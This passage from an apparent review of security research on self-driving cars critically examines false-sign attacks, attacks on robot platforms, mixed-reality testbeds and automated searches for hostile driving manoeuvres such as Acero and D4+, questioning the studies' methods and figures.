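If a false sign fools the detector at moment *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, it fails overall only by failing every time, so it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ).

If an approach has ten independent moments, a hiding attack that must work at all of them, and has a 90% chance at each, succeeds on 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. A false sign that must work at least once, and has a 10% chance at each moment, succeeds on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To succeed on half of all approaches, the hiding attack would need a 93% chance at each moment and the false sign would need 7%.

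Treating the ten moments as independent is a simplification, because a detector's misses on a real road tend to come in bursts. At the other extreme, if all ten moments succeed or fail together, the hiding attack works on 90% of approaches and the false sign on 10%, so memory makes no difference. A real approach probably lies between these extremes. An attack's chance of success at each moment also changes as the car gets closer to the sign.

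A developer could require more detections before the memory stores a sign, which would make the false-sign attack less likely to succeed but the hiding attack more likely to. If the car in this example stored a sign only after three detections, the false sign would succeed on 7% of approaches. The hiding attack, during which the detector still recognizes the sign 10% of the time, would succeed on 93%.

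The NDSS researchers designed new success measures that account for memory and used them to re-examine existing attacks. Some results contradicted claims in the earlier papers. But memory cannot fully explain the low success rate on commercial cars. It makes false-sign attacks easier, so something else must have stopped the ones that failed.

### False signs on two production cars

Ma and colleagues designed patterns that a car reads as a road sign but most people do not. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign. The researchers tested the patterns on production cars from two leading brands, whose names they withheld as part of responsible disclosure. One pattern imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a children-crossing sign.

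Ma and colleagues drove past each pattern ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the pattern either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the car's displays. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. The NDSS study's figure was far lower, at 6.67%, but its researchers were testing how many of a range of older attacks still worked, while Ma and colleagues tested one new method, designed to carry over to unfamiliar models, on two cars.

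A car's memory of signs can also distort the test results. If the car stores a false sign on the first pass, it may display that sign on the next nine without detecting anything. Ma and colleagues therefore moved the car away after each run and made sure that its memory had cleared. In a test of a hiding attack, one earlier pass without the attack could instead store the real sign and make every later attempt fail.

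The researchers also filmed a false stop sign and ran ordinary detectors on the video. The share of frames in which the attack worked fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. They still expect a car that remembers detected signs to be fooled on every approach. If the attack has an independent 47.8% chance of working at each of ten moments, the chance of at least one success is 99.8%. That figure is calculated from detector results, not measured in a night-time test of a production car.

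A false sign on the dashboard does not necessarily change how a car drives, and Ma and colleagues did not report that either production car slowed down. They tested the effect on driving in the CARLA simulator, where the car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for three older patterns. They attribute the difference to distance. Their pattern worked from as far as 30 m away, while one of the older ones worked only within about 15 m, which left the car too little time to respond. A single detection may be enough for a car to store a false sign, but it has to happen early enough to affect the driving.

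### Experiments on small self-driving platforms

Researchers can install any driving software on a small robot car and let an attack turn the wheels without endangering anyone. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used two such robots, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3, and took their main measurements on the more powerful Yahboom. Its simple software uses a neural network to choose a point on the road ahead from the lower half of each camera image, and a controller steers towards that point. The robot drove at 1 to 2 m/s. The researchers tested each attack in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack.

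The tests measured how far the robot's steering moved from its usual value, on the robot's own scale rather than in degrees, and how much the rate at which it processed camera frames fell.

| What the attack did | Average steering deviation | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal driving) | 0.018 | – |
| Overwrote the steering commands | 0.723 | 0.3% |
| Altered the image in ten computed steps | 0.419 | 68.5% |
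| Replaced the image with an artificial road | 0.342 | 0.8% |
| Projected false lane lines onto the track | 0.274 | None |
| Altered the image in one computed step | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| Discarded camera frames | 0.083 | 74.8% |

Of these attacks, only the projected lane lines came from outside the robot. The others assume that the attacker has already broken into its software, so some of the results are unsurprising, since anyone who can overwrite the steering commands can steer the car. The ten-step attack caused a large fall in frame rate partly because the robot's own computer had to calculate the attack while driving. An attacker who calculated it elsewhere would not slow the robot in this way.

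The result for projected lines is the most relevant to an attacker on the street. The lines moved the steering about fifteen times as far from its usual value as normal variation did, without slowing the software. But Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the robot's actual path, and they note that their figures do not directly measure lane departures, collisions or recovery. A large steering deviation lasting a few frames may matter less than a small one lasting several seconds.

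A second small-platform experiment, in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested an attack by another road user. The attacker drives in front of a self-driving car and uses a changeable screen on the back of their own vehicle to try to lead the car to a different destination while it appears to drive normally. In the CARLA simulator, this worked on 34 of 39 routes against TCP, an agent also used in the earlier steering experiments, and on the same number against the newer agent SimLingo.

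In a much narrower physical test, Sun and colleagues ran TCP on a Donkey Car, a small hobby platform, and told it always to go straight. They showed it patterns on a phone screen in a fixed order, under two kinds of lighting. Without a pattern, the steering angle averaged 1.4° and 0.3° to the right. A pattern meant to turn the car left produced an average of 20.5° to the left. Patterns meant to turn it right produced averages of 13.1° and 10.0° to the right. With a "straight" pattern, the average was 0.2° in one setting but 5.3° to the left in the other.

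This confirms that a picture on a real screen, seen through a real camera, can turn the wheels in the intended direction, but it doesn't confirm that the longer attack works. The two sequences lasted about 18 and 12 seconds and involved no junctions, traffic or destination. The order of the patterns was fixed, so the test also left out the step in which the attacker chooses the next picture by watching the victim. The car also had no planned turn for the attack to override. In the earlier simulations, a check against the planned route kept TCP in its lane.

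In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) tested defences on a third platform, the Quanser QCar. In one experiment they blinded its depth camera, which measures distances, and in the other they tampered with its perception software. One detector compares the car's behaviour with a model of normal driving and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Another regularly computes a digital fingerprint of the software files to check for changes. After an alarm, a trusted backup module takes over from the faulty one. They report that they detected both attacks and that the car could keep operating.

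The fingerprint check protects only against attackers who get inside the car. It can't detect a printed pattern or a driver who cuts in, because neither changes any files. Detecting abnormal behaviour could in principle catch such attacks, but as Tsai and colleagues acknowledge, normal driving is hard to model accurately, and mistakes in the model lead to false alarms or missed attacks.

Small platforms also differ from road cars in ways that affect the outcome of an attack. A robot travelling at 2 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² stops in 0.33 seconds and 0.33 m. A road car braking equally hard from 30 mph needs 2.2 seconds and 15 m. The time a perception error must last to cause a collision therefore differs, and a car that reacts late has much more momentum. When Nguyen and colleagues' attack cut the frame rate from about 30 to 7.5 frames a second, their robot travelled at most 27 cm between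 frames. A car at 30 mph would travel 1.8 m. The comparison isn't exact, because lanes on a model track are also narrower. Still, a small change in steering at walking pace is weak evidence that a road car would stay in its lane.

Nguyen and colleagues' robots also relied on one camera, with no lidar or radar to check it against, and they caution that their results may not apply to larger systems. A road car's tracker, map or emergency brake might stop an attack that succeeds on a robot. But a road car also runs heavier software, which the robots lack and an attack might exploit.

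### A full-size car that never acted on its errors

An experiment on a full-size vehicle is not necessarily a system-level test. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on an Audi Q8 with lidar, six cameras and the Autoware driving system as it drove through three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. They tested three kinds of model that predict the car's own path from 97 numbers describing its motion, its lane position and the ten nearest road users.

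Without an attack, the predicted positions were less than 8 cm from the car's actual path. A simple attack that slightly changed the 97 numbers increased the error at the end of the predicted path by 1.8 to 2.9 m. A stronger attack often increased it by more than 5 m, and in the worst case by nearly 8 m, which would put a car in another lane or beyond the junction.

For safety, Mohan and colleagues did not let the models' predictions control the Audi's steering or brakes, so this was an open-loop test. It shows that the models can make large errors on live data from a real car, but not what would happen if the car acted on those errors.

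The attack also allowed unrealistic inputs. Mohan and colleagues let each of the 97 numbers change by up to 0.05, whatever it represented. For a distance in metres, this is a plausible 5 cm error. But some of the numbers are codes for an object's type, such as a car or a pedestrian, or mark whether an object exists. Those should be whole numbers, and a working perception system would never produce a value such as 2.05. Some of the 8 m error may therefore depend on inputs that no attacker could create from the street.

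### Real cars in simulated traffic

In a closed-loop test, a full-size car reacts to the attack, and if the attacking vehicle is also real, the two might collide. One solution is to drive the real car on a test track and simulate some or all of the traffic around it. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe a large platform of this kind in *VP-AutoTest*. It has 14 self-driving cars, remotely controlled vehicles with soft foam bodies, dummies, roadside sensors and a digital copy of the track. A traffic simulator adds virtual vehicles to the copy. The real car receives their positions over a data link and responds as if they were on the track, and they respond to it. A person at a driving simulator can also control one of the other vehicles.

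During an attack, the real car continuously sends its position, speed and acceleration to a program in the cloud. The program selects some of the surrounding vehicles and makes them drive aggressively, for example by cutting in or braking suddenly. If the real car handles this well, the program makes those vehicles drive more aggressively.

Cui and colleagues compared tests with and without these adaptive opponents. They counted an event as hazardous if the time to collision fell below 2.5 seconds. The opponents raised the frequency of such events from 2.64% to 5.80%. In one example, the tested car failed to give way to an oncoming vehicle while turning left. In another, it left too little room while merging and collided side to side with another vehicle.

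Doubling the number of hazardous events makes testing more efficient, but those events were not necessarily near-crashes. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 mph with 2.5 seconds to go is 33 m away, and it can stop in 26 m even with gentle braking. Cui and colleagues do not say how many runs the percentages are based on. The driving software in their examples was also a research method, so the figures are weak evidence about commercial cars. The opponents received exact measurements from the victim itself, whereas a hostile driver would have to estimate its speed by eye.

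Simulators often simplify a real vehicle's brakes, tyres, body movement and onboard computer delays. In one of the platform's tests, which involved no attacker, three real and three virtual vehicles crossed a junction using a method that had worked in simulation. One real car slowed down more gently than its simulated counterpart, which caused another car to make an emergency stop in the middle of the junction.

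When a safety driver takes over in a dangerous situation, the platform can also copy the scene into its simulator and let the driving software continue there. In Cui and colleagues' example, the driver braked during a left turn to let an oncoming vehicle pass. The simulation suggested that the software could have completed the turn safely, because the oncoming vehicle would have slowed down. That assumption is reasonable for most drivers, but a hostile driver might speed up, so the method could wrongly clear the software in a security test.

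Virtual traffic also leaves out part of the car's task, because the car receives the virtual vehicles' positions as data and does not have to find them with its cameras and lidar. Such a test can expose bad planning around an aggressive driver, but it cannot show whether the car would have noticed that driver in time. Another limitation is delay, since communication with the platform's roadside units can take up to 200 milliseconds. A car at 30 mph moves 2.7 m in that time, which could decide whether two vehicles touch in a close encounter.

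Cui and colleagues checked the platform by running five kinds of traffic situation both with virtual vehicles and with only real ones. The recorded movements agreed closely, with correlations between 0.985 and 0.993. The tests with virtual vehicles produced more oscillation, which the researchers attribute to delays and simplified models of the background vehicles. For security purposes, the correlations probably overstate the match, because the researchers first stretched and compressed the recordings in time to align them. This hides timing differences, and in a near-collision half a second can matter more than the overall shape of the path. The comparison also used ordinary human drivers in the background rather than adaptive opponents.

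Another platform, MetAdv (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *METADV*), combines attacks through driving with attacks on the car's perception. Its top layer generates the attack, its middle layer runs the scene in CARLA, and its bottom layer passes commands to physical vehicles. A language model takes an ordinary traffic scene and proposes a road user who could threaten the self-driving car. The platform then adds other vehicles whose movements make a collision more likely. Testers can add two more types of attack to this scenario: 23 kinds of digital interference with sensor data, and ten attacks that change the appearance of physical objects.

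MetAdv works with two small laboratory vehicles and with commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. It can also record a driver's brain activity and eye movements and count how often the driver takes over. These measurements help test whether a human in a Level 2 car would notice an attack and respond in time, which is missing from other experiments in this section. Takeover counts are an imperfect measure of this because a nervous driver may intervene when the car was about to recover, and a trusting driver may not intervene at all.

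So far, however, Liu and colleagues' three-page paper on MetAdv describes a tool more than it provides evidence about cars. It reports no counts of collisions, takeovers or successful attacks, and doesn't explain how a commercial car with closed software receives the simulated scene. If the car receives only some of what its sensors would normally detect, it may respond differently than it would on the road.

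*Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) linked a real automated shuttle bus to a real cyclist without putting them in the same place. The cyclist rode a stationary bicycle and saw the bus in a virtual street. The bus ran on a test stand, where its camera received images of the cyclist and it reacted to the cyclist's gestures. The bus's perception system therefore had to detect the cyclist, unlike the virtual vehicles in VP-AutoTest. The researchers compared the bus's path in this setup with its path on a proving ground in three manoeuvres (a straight drive with a stop, a circle and a double lane change). This was not a security test, because the bus was following a cooperative cyclist, but the same setup would let a person play the attacker without risking injury.

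Modelling such a person in software is harder. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a cheaper design that connects CARLA to small physical robots, and describes the uncertain interactions between human-driven and automated vehicles as a major open challenge. A program that drives the other vehicle can repeat an encounter thousands of times, but how useful the result is depends on whether a human would, or could, drive that way.

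## Automated searches for attacks by another driver

A computer can drive an attacking car through thousands of simulated encounters and keep the ones that end badly for the ego vehicle. The first programs of this kind looked for crashes, whether or not anyone would cause them on purpose. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) ran one of them, *AV-FUZZER*, against version 3.5 of Apollo in the LGSVL simulator.

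AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with random scenarios, each consisting of a list of manoeuvres for the other cars, such as speeding up, slowing down or changing lane. It runs each scenario and repeatedly calculates the ego vehicle's safety potential,

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop.

Here *d*_safe is the distance the ego vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. A scenario's score is the lowest δ in the run. The program is more likely to keep low-scoring scenarios for the next round, in which it changes some manoeuvres at random and swaps cars between scenarios. After a near miss, it searches longer among small variations of that scenario. When progress stalls, it restarts with scenarios unlike any it has tried.

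In 20 hours, AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes, which Li and colleagues sorted into five types. In the same time, a random search found one crash and a method based on reinforcement learning found five. Another 180 hours of AV-Fuzzer produced 46 more crashes but no new type, so the search had probably found most of the crash types it could reach on the two roads tested.

The researchers counted a crash as Apollo's fault if it ran into a vehicle ahead or failed to give way. They set no similar rules for the other cars, which could merge with too little room and be hit from behind. A hostile driver who wants to walk away from the scene would avoid many of these crashes.

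### An attacker who stays unhurt and within the law

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) present Acero, a program that searches for attacks by another driver. The attacker controls one car near the ego vehicle and wants the ego vehicle to break a safety rule, preferably by hitting someone else. The attacker also wants to keep their own car undamaged and break no traffic law, so that they can deny responsibility. The researchers call this a low-liability attack. Most programs that generate dangerous traffic report whether a collision happened but not who was responsible, according to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

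Acero puts seven limits on the attacking car. It must:

- obey traffic signals and signs, including speed limits
- stay on the correct side of the road
- never brake and accelerate at the same time
- use less than 60% of full throttle, braking and steering
- hit nothing
- keep a safe time to collision from a vehicle it is following
- keep a safe time to collision when it changes lane.

Only the first two limits represent traffic law. Song and colleagues chose them because they are much the same in every country, but many countries also punish careless or dangerous driving, which none of the seven limits would detect. The researchers write that the manoeuvres look innocent to an outside observer, but they did not ask any observers, and they describe some of the manoeuvres as erratic or abrupt. The two safe-distance limits are based on time to collision, so they still let the attacking car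 drive very close to another vehicle at the same speed. The limits keep the attacker out of a crash, but the experiment cannot show whether a court or an insurer would find the attacker blameless.

### Safety rules that a program can check

A search also needs an exact definition of failure. Song and colleagues adapted safety standards from NHTSA into seven rules and wrote them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. The rule for following another car is

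□(TTC(ego vehicle, car ahead) > τ).

The box means "always" and TTC is the time to collision with the car ahead, so the rule requires TTC to stay above a threshold τ throughout the run. The other rules have the same form.

| What the ego vehicle must always do | Quantity that must stay above a limit | Automation level |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in its lane | Distance to the edge of the lane | 2 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | Time to collision with that car | 2 |
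| Keep out of forbidden areas, such as pavements | Distance to the nearest such area | 3 and 4 |
| Respond to stationary obstacles | Time to collision with the obstacle | 3 and 4 |
| Respond to cars that change into its lane | Time to collision with that car | 3 and 4 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles that stray towards it | Time to collision with that vehicle | 3 and 4 |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Time to collision with each of them | 3 and 4 |

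A formula of this kind is either true or false, which gives a search little to work with. If the ego vehicle kept the rule in two runs, the program needs to know in which of them it came closer to breaking it. The robustness value supplies this. For the two rules about position it is the distance in the table, and for the other five it is

robustness = TTC − τ.

For most of these rules, τ is the time the ego vehicle needs to stop under full braking. Song and colleagues add a human reaction time for following another car, a Level 2 function with a human supervisor. If the car needs 2.2 seconds to stop and the driver needs one second to react, τ is 3.2 seconds. The robustness value is then 1.8 at a time to collision of 5 seconds. At 3 seconds it is −0.2, and the negative value means the rule is broken.

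Breaking the rule does not always lead to a crash, because the threshold includes a safety margin. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time without braking. It can therefore still stop before a stationary obstacle if it brakes fully when the time to collision is just over half its stopping time.

### How Acero searches

Acero attacks one rule at a time. It places the two cars at random starting positions and speeds, then tries a range of steering, braking and acceleration commands for the attacking car. After each trial, it calculates the ego vehicle's robustness value, checks the seven limits and rewinds the scene. It keeps the command that lowered the value most without breaking any of the limits. If several commands tie, it keeps the one that brings the attacking car closest to the ego vehicle. It then repeats the process from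 the new position, concentrating on commands that continue the same movement. The search ends when the robustness value falls below zero or the program has tried its maximum number of commands.

Driving software stores recent camera images, so rewinding a simulation takes more than moving the two cars back a few metres. To rewind, Acero restarts the simulator and repeats every earlier command. This assumes that the same commands lead to the same situation each time.

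Programmers call this approach hill climbing. It is quick, but it can miss an attack whose first step makes the ego vehicle temporarily safer. AV-Fuzzer avoids that problem by scoring whole scenarios. Unlike a real driver, who gets one attempt, Acero's attacker can try dozens of commands at the same instant and keep the best one.

### What the search found

Song and colleagues used CARLA to test openpilot 0.8.6 for the two Level 2 rules and Autoware 1.14.0, which aims at Level 4, for the other five. They ran 500 tests for each rule in a simple scene with default weather, and another 500 in a busier scene with varied weather and an added road sign, pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle.

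| Rule | Software | Violations, simple scenes | Violations, busier scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 63 | 38 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 40 | 78 |
| Keep out of forbidden areas | Autoware | 0 | 0 |
| Respond to stationary obstacles | Autoware | 8 | 6 |
| Respond to cars changing lane | Autoware | 42 | 15 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles | Autoware | 9 | 13 |
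| Respond to pedestrians and cyclists | Autoware | 17 | 12 |

Acero found 341 violations in 7,000 tests, or 4.87%. The rate was 11% for openpilot and 2.4% for Autoware, but the two systems were tested against entirely different rules, so these rates can't show which is safer. The overall rate also isn't an estimate of how often a hostile driver would succeed, because it depends on how Acero chose the starting positions. For some rules, most of the successful attacks began from a narrow range of positions.

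The ego vehicle hit another vehicle in 57.8% of the violations, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5%, and a stationary object in 7%. The remaining violations were all lane departures. Openpilot left its lane 101 times but hit something only 10 of those times. Every violation of the other rules ended in a collision, which is surprising because a negative robustness value leaves some room to avoid a collision. Perhaps the researchers counted only crashes as violations of these rules, or perhaps the software rarely braked hard enough to avoid a crash.

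Song and colleagues believe extra traffic hindered the attacker, because violations fell from 179 in the simple scenes to 162 in the busier ones. This explanation fits the results for most rules, but violations of the car-following rule nearly doubled. The weather also changed between the two sets of tests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of traffic from that of weather.

Autoware never entered a forbidden area because it plans its route before departure and keeps to it unless it receives a new destination. The CARLA agents that resisted steering attacks were similarly protected by a check against their planned route. In both cases, the attacker could not influence the information that kept the car on course.

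### How many of the crashes belong to the attacker

Some of the violations might have happened without an attacker. To measure how much the search contributed, Song and colleagues also ran 700 tests in which the attacking car respected its limits but ignored the robustness value. They report a higher success rate with guidance from the robustness value for six of the seven rules. The two rates were about the same for the rule on pedestrians and cyclists. They explain that Autoware often failed to detect such small moving objects, so it hit them whatever the attacking car did.

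If that is right, up to 29 of Autoware's 122 violations are ordinary detection failures that happened near an attacker. But there is some evidence against it. Acero chose at random between cars, SUVs and trucks for the attacking vehicle, yet all 17 violations of this rule in the simple scenes involved a truck. A truck hides more of the road, so the attacker's presence may have mattered even if its exact manoeuvre did not. Repeating the 29 tests without the attacking vehicle would show whether its presence mattered. The researchers describe such a check for one attack involving a stationary obstacle, in which Autoware stopped normally without the attacker.

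The paper also gives two different success rates for the unguided tests. The same sentence reports that they found attacks in 1.4% of cases and that this was 16 of 700, which is 2.3%. Guidance raised the success rate by a factor of about 3.5 if 1.4% is correct, or about two if 2.3% is.

Guidance is also slow because of the rewinding. A guided test of openpilot took about 251 seconds on average, while an unguided one would have taken about 12, including the time to set up the scene. A tester could run about 20 unguided tests in the time needed for one guided test. If the unguided success rate for openpilot was near the overall average, random driving would have found more violations per hour, though perhaps less varied ones. With Autoware, setting up the scene takes more than five minutes with or without guidance, so a guided test took only 1.6 times as long as an unguided one. The guidance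 was probably worth the extra time in that case.

Song and colleagues also compared Acero with AV-Fuzzer. They grouped the 341 attacks into 28 clusters by the similarity of the attacking car's path. AV-Fuzzer could find seven of the clusters. The other 21 needed safety rules that it doesn't support or finer control than its simple instructions allow. But AV-Fuzzer covers only car-following and lane changes, which account for 12 of the 28 clusters, so seven out of 12 is a fairer measure of how well it searches.

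When the researchers switched off the limits on the attacker for these two rules, the attacking car and the ego vehicle collided 24 times in car-following tests and 27 times in lane-change tests. That is at least three times the rate of violations Acero had found with the limits on. A search that ignores the attacker's own safety will therefore report many more crashes, which most attackers would have good reason to avoid.

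### Missing safeguards

None of the simulated cars had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Song and colleagues accept that it might have prevented some of the crashes, but argue that it wouldn't prevent all of them. Manufacturers test it mainly on collisions straight ahead, they say, it often misses pedestrians and cyclists, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. These points are reasonable, but 118 of the 250 collisions came from the car-following rule, and emergency braking should help most when a car is following another.

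In the simulation, openpilot used only a camera, although in a real car it may also use radar. It also lacked a human driver ready to take over, which a Level 2 system should have. The results are therefore informative about the software on its own, but they overstate the danger to a car with an attentive driver.

### Repeating an attack

An attacker who finds a manoeuvre in a simulator must still make it work on a real road, where the weather varies and the attacker's control of the car is imperfect. To estimate how hard that would be, Song and colleagues picked one attack at random from each of the 28 clusters and replayed it under changed conditions.

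In the first test, they replayed each attack in 14 kinds of simulated weather. On average, the attacks on openpilot worked in 36.8% of these conditions and the attacks on Autoware in 22.9%. The most durable attack worked in ten of the 14, and four of the attacks on Autoware worked in none. Rain lowered the success rate slightly, mostly because it made the attacking car crash.

In the second test, the researchers changed every throttle, brake and steering command by a random amount of up to 5% and replayed each attack ten times. The attack succeeded, with the attacker still within its limits, in 25.4% of replays against openpilot and 26.7% against Autoware, or 73 of 280 replays in total. Song and colleagues conclude that a human driver who can't follow the path exactly could still carry out these attacks.

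The test does not fully support that conclusion. Few drivers could repeat a sequence of pedal and steering movements to within 5%, and the test changed only the size of each movement, not the timing, the starting positions or the speeds of the two cars, all of which a human attacker would also get slightly wrong. However, a human might succeed more often than the replayed attacker, which follows a fixed list of commands, because a human could watch the ego vehicle and correct mistakes.

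The experiment also lacks a control in which the attacks are replayed with nothing changed. Driving simulators do not always give the same result twice, and if an unaltered attack worked only half the time, half of the failures would have nothing to do with weather or human error. The four attacks that failed in all 14 kinds of weather are suspicious for this reason, since three of them, going by the paper's numbering, came from scenes with CARLA's default weather.

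A success rate of one in four would be useful to an attacker who wants any crash and can keep trying, but much less useful to one who wants to look innocent. Each failure may damage the attacker's own car, and repeated attempts near the same vehicle are hard to explain as an accident.

### Why the cars failed

Four of the researchers examined the driving logs by hand and assigned one cause to each of the 28 clusters.

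In 13 clusters, the attacking car blocked the ego vehicle's view of an obstacle, which the ego vehicle either never detected or detected only about a second before the crash. Human drivers have the same problem behind a large vehicle, but they usually slow down, and they remember what they saw before it blocked the view. Openpilot uses only a short history of camera images, so in one case it failed to follow a bend that a human would have remembered. Song and colleagues suggest more sensors, since one car can't easily hide an object from cameras in several positions.

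Ten clusters came from perception errors with an unobstructed view, in which the software mislabelled an object, lost track of it or predicted its path wrongly. In one case, Autoware correctly detected a moving car and a stationary one, but then assigned the moving car's predicted path to the stationary car. It expected the stationary car to move out of the way, and drove into it. Testing the detector alone would not have revealed this error, because it had detected both cars correctly.

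In the remaining five clusters, all from Autoware, perception worked but the planner still chose a path that led to a crash. The researchers traced three of the five to a parameter that controls how the planner slows down for obstacles. Its default value was wrongly set to zero, which made the planner skip that step. When they changed the value and replayed one of the attacks, Autoware avoided the crash. The code also shows why the setting mattered. The replay alone would be weak evidence, because the unaltered software often avoided a crash when conditions changed slightly.

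A search can be valuable to a developer even if it reveals little about the threat to cars in use. The search in this case exposed a real fault that took a one-line change to fix, but an operator who had already set the parameter properly would never have been vulnerable to that attack.

The results also concern old versions of the software. *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by members of the Acero team and a second group in California. They built new links from the CARLA simulator to Autoware and to openpilot, the latter of which neither CARLA nor openpilot officially supports. They do not report repeating the 28 attacks on newer versions, so it is unknown whether current versions of openpilot or Autoware have the same weaknesses. Song and colleagues informed the developers of both.

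### Making other cars collide: D4 and D4+

The California group studied an attacker who never touches the target and makes other vehicles collide behind them. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, placed four cars in one lane of a simulated highway in CARLA, with the attacker in front. They assumed traffic so dense that nobody could change lane. The three cars behind used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. It calculates acceleration as

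*a* = *K*ₚ × (actual gap − desired gap) + *K*ᵥ × (speed of car ahead − own speed),

where *K*ₚ and *K*ᵥ are constants that determine how strongly the car reacts. Since each car responds only to the one in front, a disturbance at the head of the line passes backwards from car to car, and it can grow on the way.

The attacker has two aims, which the researchers write as one formula. Let *d*₀ be the distance between the attacker and the first follower, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ the distances between the followers. The attacker wants

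F(*d*₁ ≤ *d*_safe or *d*₂ ≤ *d*_safe) and G(*d*₀ > *d*_safe).

F means "eventually" and G means "always", as the box does in Acero's rules. So two of the followers must collide at some point, and the attacker must stay clear of the first follower throughout.

This formula also has a robustness value. By the usual convention, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the lowest value during the run and "eventually" the highest. The attacker's score is therefore the smaller of two numbers, one for how close the followers came to colliding and one for how far the attacker stayed from danger. Making the followers collide doesn't raise the score if the attacker is hit as well. The sign is the reverse of Acero's, so a positive value means that the attack has succeeded, and the program looks for the highest score.

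Each trial requires a full simulation, and there is no formula that tells the program in which direction the score will rise. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching with few trials. It builds a statistical model of the score from the results so far. For any untried setting *x*, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The program uses both to choose the next trial, runs it, and updates the model with the result. A common rule is to choose the setting with the largest expected improvement,

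E[max(0, *f*(*x*) − *f*_best)],

where *f*(*x*) is the uncertain score of the new setting and *f*_best is the best score so far. A setting can rank highly because the model predicts a good score or because the model knows little about that region, so the search divides its effort between improving known attacks and exploring.

In the original D4, from 2024, the attacker followed one of two fixed patterns of braking and acceleration, and the program adjusted only a few numbers, such as the timing and strength. With Bayesian optimisation, the two patterns produced 246 and 178 successful attacks. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples settings and shifts its sampling towards the better ones, found 185 and 169. Most of the crashes were mild, with an average speed difference of 6 to 9 km/h between the colliding cars, although the worst reached 25 km/h.

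The success of an attack depended heavily on the following distance. When the cars followed very closely, the first follower usually hit the attacker, which counts as a failed attack. A long distance gave the cruise control time to respond. Successful attacks were concentrated at intermediate distances, so a developer can prevent many of them by choosing a longer distance.

D4+ dropped the fixed patterns and let the program choose how hard to brake or accelerate at regular intervals, with a smooth curve filling in the values between. The program attacked both while the cars were setting off from rest and after they had reached a steady speed. Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 successful attacks from rest and 1,840 at steady speed.

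The increase from 246 to 1,840 exaggerates the gain, because D4+ tested more following distances and three target speeds instead of one. If the researchers tested distances in whole metres and ran their stated 100 trials for each combination, the success rate rose from about 31% to about 47%. The freer search also found attacks that the fixed patterns didn't allow, including some in which the attacker tries again after failing. Some of its crashes happened at following distances that the researchers say could otherwise be considered safe.

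The choice of search method mattered more when the attacks were less constrained. Cross-entropy had found nearly as many attacks as Bayesian optimisation with the fixed patterns, but in D4+ it found only 369 from rest and 869 at steady speed. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues think that 100 trials were too few for cross-entropy. A high count can also come from many variations on a few weaknesses, because Bayesian optimisation concentrates on regions where it has already succeeded. When the researchers grouped its attacks for the most vulnerable settings, they found only two or three distinct patterns.

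In both versions the attacker fixes all the commands before the run begins. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker that uses its own simulated lidar to choose steering and acceleration during the run. In a single lane it averaged 104 successful attacks in 1,000 runs, far fewer than the 528 for cross-entropy. On a highway with several lanes, where the target cars could also change lane, it did somewhat better than cross-entropy, with 155 against 118. An attacker that reacts is more like a human one, but these results do not show that it is generally more dangerous.

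All three experiments tested simple controllers, not complete self-driving systems. The cruise control in D4+ works from the gap to the car ahead and the cars' speeds. It has no detector or tracker that could fail, and its published design includes no separate emergency brake. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues leave Apollo and Autoware to future work. According to Celik and colleagues, complete systems are hard to test partly because the search tools advance a simulation in fixed steps, while Autoware runs in real time. Autoware could not run any faster, so each trial was slow. They report comparative results for their new search method only on a grid, a mathematical test function and a simulated robot arm.

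### What the attacker has to know

Song and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which software the ego vehicle runs and can measure the vehicle's speed and relative position with sensors on the attacking car. Acero is a black-box method, but it needs a working copy of the software to test hundreds of times.

This assumption is no problem for a developer, who owns the software and wants to find its faults, but it limits which systems an attacker can test this way. Anyone can download openpilot or Autoware, but an outsider has no copy of the software in a Waymo or a Tesla.

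Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, argue that a security test should estimate how hard it is for an attacker to find a failure. A fixed list of tests can't do this, because an attacker can look for cases outside the list. In their example, the attacker prints a pattern on a stop sign to defeat a defence that compares the output of two detectors with the car's position and a map. Some sets of tests showed no difference between this defence and none. A search of 150 rounds failed to defeat it. Each simulation took about an hour of computing, so the search gives a rough idea of the effort an attacker would need.

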